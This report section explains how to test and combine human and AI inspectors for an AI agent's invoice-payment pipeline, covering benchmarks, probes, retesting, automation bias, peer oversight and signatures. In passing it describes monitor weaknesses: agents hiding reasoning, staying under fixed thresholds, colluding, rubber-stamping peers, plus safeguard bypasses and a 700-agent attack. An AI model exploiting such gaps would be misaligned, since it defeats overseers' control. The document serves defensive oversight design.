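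In 2025, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. Scores have since risen. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.2% for the agent and 55.2% for the step on the generated teams, and 63.8% and 29.3% on the hand-built team. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.4% for the step on the generated teams and 33.3% on the hand-built team.

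Much of the improvement comes from better models. Claude Opus 5 found the right step for the generated teams 46.4% of the time just by reading the log from start to finish. Bakish and colleagues got the rest of the improvement by having the model first map which agent had used which earlier result, then work backwards from the visible error, checking the original log at each stage. An inspector could trace a bad payment in much the same way, from the released amount back to the edit of the bank details.

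These scores show that current methods often can't locate the origin of an error in a long run, even with the whole record, so an automated inspector's explanation deserves less trust than its flag. The scores aren't enough to qualify an inspector, because every run in the benchmark had failed and the model was told this. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a model would flag a run with nothing wrong. An inspector at a decision point has to decide whether anything is wrong at all, which is harder. Its job is also easier in some respects, because it can hold a payment without knowing which agent caused the problem.

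Poor verdicts on single runs can still be useful in aggregate. For the hand-built team, all three of the 2025 methods identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, though they were usually wrong about the exact step. A program like that could help an auditor decide which agent to repair, but it shouldn't release payments.

Jin and colleagues' results also show the danger of testing on familiar faults. Their method found the right step 91.4% of the time on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other runs from the same benchmark. Its best score on the original Who&When, after training on a separate collection, was about half that. The newer benchmark is easier, which explains part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Luna, without such training, scored 63.6% on it and 32.0% on the original's generated teams. But the trained method's lead over Luna was also larger on the familiar benchmark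 (28 points) than on the unfamiliar one (13 points). A supplier that trains and tests its inspector on frauds from the same generator will get a similarly inflated score.

### What AI companies report about their own monitors

AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other AI systems during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). The paper suggests using measurements of these monitors to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. It is better to measure what a monitor can catch before installing it than afterward.

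Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, describes probes as a practical, deployed part of safety systems for frontier models. Anthropic's probes are built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they did well when testers attacked them. Google DeepMind's are built to detect help with hacking, which is harder to recognise. Known ways of bypassing the safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

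Both companies designed these probes to catch people misusing a model, so the results are weak evidence about whether a probe would catch an agent that ignores its instructions while working for an honest user. Most companies need an inspector that can catch the second problem.

Anthropic also runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026, its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A company can still use such a monitor to hold extra payments for review, since a mistaken hold only wastes time, but it shouldn't release a payment just because the monitor didn't flag it.

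### When to test again

A software inspector can change overnight if its provider updates the model behind it, whereas a human clerk who passes a test is much the same a month later. The agent being inspected and the work can also change.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or new settings, for the agent | It makes different mistakes or writes less about its reasoning | Faults taken from the new agent's own work |
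| A new model, instruction or threshold for the inspector | Either error rate can rise | All planted faults and sound cases, with the old and new versions side by side |
| A new tool, data connection or log format | The inspector sees less, or reads it less well | Cases that depend on the new source |
| New suppliers, invoice layouts or kinds of fraud | Sound invoices look odd and frauds look normal | Recent invoices and recent frauds |

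Changing the agent's model most affects an inspector that reads the agent's reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The agent's settings can have a similar effect. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, so a company that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money may also raise its inspector's miss rate.

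A larger model doesn't always make a better inspector. Jin and colleagues built their method on three sizes of the same model. The largest did best on three sets of failures, and the other two did best on one each. An upgrade could therefore lower the average miss rate while making the inspector worse at catching the fault that matters most to the company.

The format of the log can greatly affect how many faulty steps an inspector finds. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, Claude Sonnet 4 went from finding 20.6% of the faulty steps to 48.4%. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points. A seemingly harmless update to the harness could undo such a gain, and the company wouldn't notice until it reran the test.

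Retesting takes little work once the test cases exist, so a company should retest after every change listed in the table and also at fixed intervals. It should hide some of the planted faults from whoever tunes the inspector, and replace those faults regularly. If the tuners can see every case, they will raise the inspector's score without necessarily making it better at finding faults.

Between full tests, inspectors who look for cracks adjust their instruments against a reference piece with known flaws, usually before each examination. A payments inspector can judge three known frauds and a few sound invoices every morning. This will reveal a broken connection or a rule that failed to load, but not a moderate decline in detection. If the miss rate had risen from 10% to 30%, the inspector would still catch all three frauds about a third of the time.

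### Whether a fixed test can qualify an inspector of open-ended work

A test contains only faults that someone has listed, but an agent that writes to customers, negotiates with suppliers and fixes its own tools can go wrong in other ways. One could conclude that no test score qualifies someone or something to inspect such an agent, because the dangerous faults are the ones missing from the test.

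This is correct about any claim to inspect "the agent's work" in general, but it applies much less to a single decision point with a stated requirement. For example, there are endless ways to persuade an agent to change a supplier's account number, but they all end in the same edit, which requires that the supplier confirmed the number through a channel on file. An inspector that checks for the confirmation doesn't need to recognise the reason given for the request. Companies should therefore narrow the inspector's job before they test the inspector, and if they can't, restrict what the agent may do.

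For some requirements, such as "the message must not mislead the customer", even the answer key is uncertain. Three experts spent 84 hours in all labelling the failures for Who&When, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, but another three experts might have settled some of them differently. A miss rate of 5% measured against such labels is therefore a rate of disagreement with one panel. It would be more honest to report how often the inspector disagrees with the experts alongside how often they disagree with one another.

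Learning from real decisions instead of a test works for false flags, since somebody checks each flagged payment and finds out whether it was sound. It works badly for misses. In the base-rate example, the 9,782 payments that passed include two frauds, and someone would have to recheck about 78% of those payments at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planted faults are an imperfect way to measure misses, but for rare faults there is often no practical alternative.

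The company can also test how an inspector handles cases outside its competence. It can plant actions that no requirement covers, such as paying a supplier in shares at the supplier's request, and count how often the inspector holds the action and reports that it has no rule for it. An inspector that confidently approves most of these actions isn't fit for open-ended work, even if it scored 299 out of 299 on forged bank letters.

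## Combining human and automated inspectors

Software can examine every payment in the purchasing pipeline, but most of its alarms may be false. A clerk can phone a supplier about a new account number, but can't make 10,000 such calls. Companies will usually want both at a decision point, and there are four main ways to combine them:

- Filtering: software flags suspicious actions, and a person decides the flagged cases.
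- Separate judging: a person and the software each examine every action, and either can hold it.
- Sampling: software decides every case, and a person rechecks some of its decisions.
- Peer checking: the agents in the pipeline check each other's work.

### A filter with a clerk behind it

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 20 faults, the software misses 10% of faults and flags 2% of sound decisions, so it raises about 218 flags, of which 18 are real. If a clerk reviews all 218 and recognises 80% of the real faults, the clerk stops about 14 (18 × 0.8 = 14.4). About 6 faults still pass, 2 because the software never flagged them and roughly 4 because the clerk released them.

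Software that catches 90% of faults and a clerk who catches 80% together catch only 72% (0.9 × 0.8), fewer than either would alone, because a fault gets through if either one misses it. If the software blocked every payment it flagged, it would stop 18 frauds. The clerk releases most of the 200 sound payments the software flagged, but also releases about four of those frauds.

The company can reduce the number of frauds the clerk releases by requiring positive evidence that a flagged payment is sound, such as a supplier's confirmation by phone. A fraud the clerk is unsure about then stays on hold. Getting this evidence takes longer. Reviewing 218 flags takes just over seven hours at two minutes each, but almost 44 hours at twelve minutes each.

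A clerk's score on an ordinary test may not predict how well the clerk reviews cases the software has flagged. The software probably flags the cruder frauds, which are also easier for a clerk to catch, but a clerk who has seen eleven false flags may approve the twelfth case without much scrutiny. The company should therefore plant its test faults in the flagged queue.

### What sampling and separate judging add

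The clerk could also check 200 of the 9,782 unflagged payments at random. This nearly doubles the work and finds an extra fault about once every thirty batches of 10,000 decisions (2 × 200/9,782 × 0.8 ≈ 0.03 per batch), so random sampling is a poor way to catch the faults that a working filter misses.

A random sample of unflagged changes is better at revealing that the filter has stopped working than at catching individual faults. If an update silently disabled the filter and all 20 faults passed unflagged, five samples of 200 would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. A targeted sample can also catch individual faults. If all 20 faults were among 500 changes of bank details, the two that the filter missed would be among about 472 unflagged changes. Checking 200 of those would find about 0.85 faults per batch on average, about twenty times as many as a random sample of the same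 size.

| Arrangement | Decisions the clerk reviews | Faults stopped, out of 20 | What happens to the 200 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 218 | about 14 | The clerk releases most of them |
| Filtering plus a random sample | 418 | about 14 | The clerk releases most of them |
| Software decides, clerk samples 200 passed payments | 200 | about 18 | They stay blocked unless someone complains |
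| Separate judging, either can hold | 10,000 | 19 to 20 | They stay on hold until someone resolves them |

Having the clerk and the software judge each decision separately stops the most faults, because a fault has to get past both. If their misses are independent, 2% of faults go undetected (0.1 × 0.2), and the share rises if they tend to miss the same ones. But the clerk has to examine every decision and will add false flags of their own, so the arrangement suits a few hundred important decisions and would be unworkable for all 10,000.

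### When the person sees the software's verdict first

Separate judging also requires that the clerk doesn't know the software's verdict. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

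A similar effect would remove most of the benefit of a second judge. A clerk who recognises 80% of the faults catches, on average, 1.6 of the two that the software misses, but would catch only 0.4 if seeing "pass" on the screen cut that rate to 20%. The second checkers at the Australian hospital had much the same problem, because the first nurse usually told them what to check.

*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, recognises this risk and suggests that a reviewer form an independent view to compare with the tool's output. For example, an auditor reviewing an AI-written list of risks might identify the risks independently. The harness can enforce this by showing the software's verdict only after the clerk has recorded one. The clerk should then see the software's reasons, which may include a fact the clerk missed, such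 as that the new account also belongs to another supplier. If the log keeps the clerk's verdicts from before and after seeing the software's output, the company can measure how often the software leads the clerk to replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

When software filters payments for a clerk, the clerk knows that it flagged every payment in the queue. The company can hide which payments were flagged by mixing in the random sample of 200 unflagged ones without labels. This lowers the share of real faults in the queue from 8% to about 4%, which may make it harder for the clerk to stay alert, so the company should watch the clerk's score on planted faults after the change.

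### Agents that check each other

Agents can check one another without a separate inspector, and *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives a mathematical account of what such checking can guarantee. It defines an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A system has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

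The main example has three lakes, A, B and C, and six factories. The factories go in order, and each must dump a load of pollutant into one of the two lakes available to it.

| Factories | Lakes they can use | Agent that decides |
|---|---|---|
| F1 and F4 | A or B | Red |
| F2 and F5 | B or C | Amber |
| F3 and F6 | A or C | Green |

Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. Suppose F1 chooses A, F2 chooses B and F3 chooses A. Lake A now has two loads, and F4 and F6 can still add to it. If both do, the fish die. Red could have prevented this by sending F4's load to B, and Green by sending F6's load to C, so both are responsible.

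The same holds for every way the fish can die. If the first three loads go to three different lakes, no lake can reach four loads, because each borders only two of the remaining factories. Otherwise, exactly one lake has two loads. The two remaining factories that border it belong to different agents, and either agent alone can save the fish. The system therefore has two-oversight.

It would have two-oversight even with only two agents, one deciding for F1 to F3 and the other for F4 to F6, since either could spread its three loads evenly. Mohsen and Naumov prove that k agents are enough whenever k-oversight is possible. Their method works backwards from the harmful outcomes and labels each position with the number of avoidable mistakes that separate it from inevitable harm. One agent controls all the positions labelled 1, another those labelled 2, and so on. To reach harm, the process has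 to pass through every label from k down to 1, and the agent in control at each label can stop it from going lower.

Some processes can't have even two-oversight. In a smaller example with three factories, F1 to F3, two loads are enough to kill the fish. If F1 chooses A and F2 chooses C, F3 kills fish whichever lake it uses. F1 and F2 couldn't have guaranteed safety either, because F3 could still have made a bad choice. Nobody is responsible under the definition, and dividing control differently can't produce two-oversight.

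Protection against k colluding agents requires (k+1)-oversight, which means at least k+1 agents could have prevented any given harm. At least one of them is therefore outside the conspiracy. In the purchasing pipeline, a company could give one agent control of suppliers' bank details and another control of payments. A fraud that needs both a false account and a released payment would then succeed only if both agents failed. Accountants call this separation of duties, and they applied it to people long before AI agents existed.

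The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that agents act one at a time and that the map of possible moves and harmful outcomes is complete. An agent must also know which position it is in, because a strategy gives a move for each position. The agent that releases payments often won't know this, because a fraudulent account number in the supplier's record looks like any other. An agent that is responsible in this sense could have prevented the harm, but it may have examined nothing.

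### Whether peers are independent inspectors

A peer agent can be an inspector if the harness holds the payment until the peer approves it, but it will rarely be independent. Agents in a pipeline usually work for the same team, and they often run on the same model and read the same records. Two copies of a model count as two agents in the mathematics, although the same forged letter may fool both.

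Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an in-house audit team would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see in an agent's work if it used a second agent of the same model family and logs from the provider. This percentage, like their others, is based on assumed values.

Incentives can also weaken peer checks. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) treats supervising agents as self-interested. Checking takes effort, so the system's designer has to reward them for it, which creates a second set of incentives to get right. Language models may not behave like the agents in this economic theory, but if a company scores its agents on invoices cleared per hour, they may learn to approve each other's work without checking it.

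The number of colluders is also hard to predict. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, far more than two or three peer checks would cover. Agents may be able to collude without communicating. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market.

An outside company's agent could be independent if it used a different model, got its evidence directly from the bank and gained nothing from a quick payment. The company relying on it should then test it like any other outside automated inspector. Ordinary peer agents should be able to hold each other's payments but never release them on their own.

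### Why a named person should sign

The argument for a human signature is that nobody can fine a program, dismiss it or strike it off a professional register. Its developer can suffer for its mistakes but probably knows nothing about the payment in question. Unless a named person signs, everyone involved can assume that someone else checked.

Auditors have long worked under such a system, and UK regulators have kept it for AI. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes its guidance on generative and agentic AI as the first from any audit regulator. Under that guidance, firms may have one model review another's work and send doubtful output to a person. But the firm and the partner in charge of the audit "retain full responsibility for audit quality", according to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. UK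 accountancy bodies take the same view of individual accountants, according to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*.

The FRC gives firms considerable freedom to decide how much a person reviews. If a tool does well in tests and trained staff use it properly, a lighter review may be appropriate. A firm may even accept more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable, for example because software examines every transaction instead of a sample. This approach is sensible, except that it treats a second look by the same model, with a different prompt, as a meaningful review. The evidence on shared errors suggests that such a review is much less useful than one by a person or a well-chosen different model.

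The United States has no equivalent guidance. Existing standards still largely govern AI in audits there, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*. In November 2025, Christina Ho, then a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, said that the board had fallen behind and that firms needed clear principles (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The board's current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

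In the PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, George Botic, another board member, doubts that auditors who never did the basic work themselves will learn enough to review an AI that does it. That would be a problem for any rule that relies on a human signature. A company that automates all its invoice matching will face the same problem when its experienced clerks retire.

### A signature without an examination

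A signature may only determine whom to blame. If a clerk signs for 10,000 payments with one click, the company can blame the clerk for any fraud among them but is no more likely to stop it. The clerk is also the person least able to fix the software or demand more time.

Two audit scandals support making a named person responsible for an inspection, but also suggest that naming one may not be enough. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis recalled reports that responsibility had become too spread out at Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after its client Enron. At Adelphia, a cable company, the audit firm had identified the risk and assigned a special review partner, but according to allegations Logothetis cites, the partner's role never became an effective control over the outcome.

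Each person who signs off should state what they did. For a large payment, a clerk might sign that they phoned the supplier on the number already on file and compared the account details. For routine payments that software releases, nobody can honestly sign that each one is sound. A manager could sign that the software caught all 29 planted frauds of a certain kind, and that the company accepts the remaining risk on payments below a certain amount. The company should compare these statements with its logs. For example, someone who signed for 300 payments in an hour spent an average of twelve seconds on each, which is too short to phone the suppliers.

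People who can be blamed for a statement also have a reason to refuse to sign it without enough time or evidence. This works only if they can refuse safely, so the signatory should be senior enough to say no or have the protection from managers that an independent inspector needs. Under these conditions, a human signature is worth requiring, though not necessarily on every verdict.

### Certified people and certified software

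Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a similar combination on a much larger scale. They worry that many limited agents trading with one another could together reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do. They want several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene in such markets. The inspectors could be certified professionals with suitable training and tools, using certified software to cover more transactions.

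Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents could overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers, so they don't rely on people alone. They want any AI judge that decides whether an agent has fulfilled a contract to come from an independent body and undergo strict performance tests. They also suggest keeping some monitoring thresholds hidden and changing them, because agents may learn to stay just below a fixed limit.

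The proposal's main gap is that it doesn't define "certified." It doesn't specify what the professionals must know, how many faults they or the software may miss, or when a certificate expires. A useful certificate would include the test results and the conditions under which they hold.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that licensed private auditors and insurers could compete to provide oversight. If the agents' owners choose the certifier, the most lenient one may win the most business, as seems to have happened with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Insurers have some reason to be strict because they pay for losses, but someone other than the owners would need to assign auditors. Tomašev and colleagues also require that the layers of oversight fail in different ways, so five certified overseers running the same model would not meet that condition.

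The plan is a research agenda, and many of its parts don't exist yet. A single company can adopt the plan's useful core now by testing its people and software separately and then together.

### Inspectors for the purchasing pipeline

The four decision points need different combinations of human and automated inspectors because they differ in how many cases there are, how exact the requirement is and how much harm one miss can do.

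| Decision point | Software | Person | What the person signs for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting new bank details | A fixed rule holds every change | A clerk phones the supplier on the old number | Each change |
| Clearing an exception | A model from another family judges separately, and rules apply current policy to every invoice | An experienced accounts clerk judges before seeing any AI verdict | Each cleared exception |
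| Releasing payment | Fixed rules check every payment | An inspector decides large or unusual payments and samples the rest | Each payment they decide, while a manager signs for the rules |
| Writing to the ledger | A program checks each entry before posting and reads the ledger afterwards | An accountant resolves mismatches | The program's test results and each correction |

A person should check every change to a supplier's bank details. A filter that missed one fraud in ten would save many calls, but a single miss would divert every later payment meant for that supplier. If the 10,000 decisions cover a month and include 500 changes, one clerk could make the twelve-minute calls in 100 hours, or well over half of their working time. The clerk shouldn't belong to the team with the payment target. Until the supplier confirms the new account number, payments can continue to the old account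 or wait.

Exceptions need judgement, so it is worth the extra work to have the clerk and the model separately examine the original invoice, the order and the delivery record. A second person decides if they disagree. The company should choose the model by testing it alongside the agent. Rules also have to cover invoices that match, because the $45,000 invoice in *TRACE* never became an exception. The clerk should check a few matched invoices each week, chosen from new suppliers and from amounts just below a threshold.

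Software can release most payments. It can check whether the account is the confirmed one, whether the company has already paid the invoice and whether the day's total to one supplier exceeds a limit. These are exact comparisons, and a fixed rule makes them more reliably than a clerk or a language model. A person should decide on payments that are too large to risk losing, that the bank can't recall or that no rule covers. If there are more than a few dozen of these a day, the company should raise the amount that triggers review or train more inspectors before reviews become hasty.

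The ledger needs the least human attention, since accountants can correct most entries and a program can compare them exactly. Before the agent posts an entry, the program checks that it matches an authorised payment and isn't already in the ledger. Afterwards, the program compares the ledger with the bank's record, regardless of what the agent reports. A wrong figure does harm when someone relies on it, so the hold point belongs between the entry and its use. The harness should keep a new entry out of reports, tax returns and the next payment run until the two records agree or an accountant has explained the difference.
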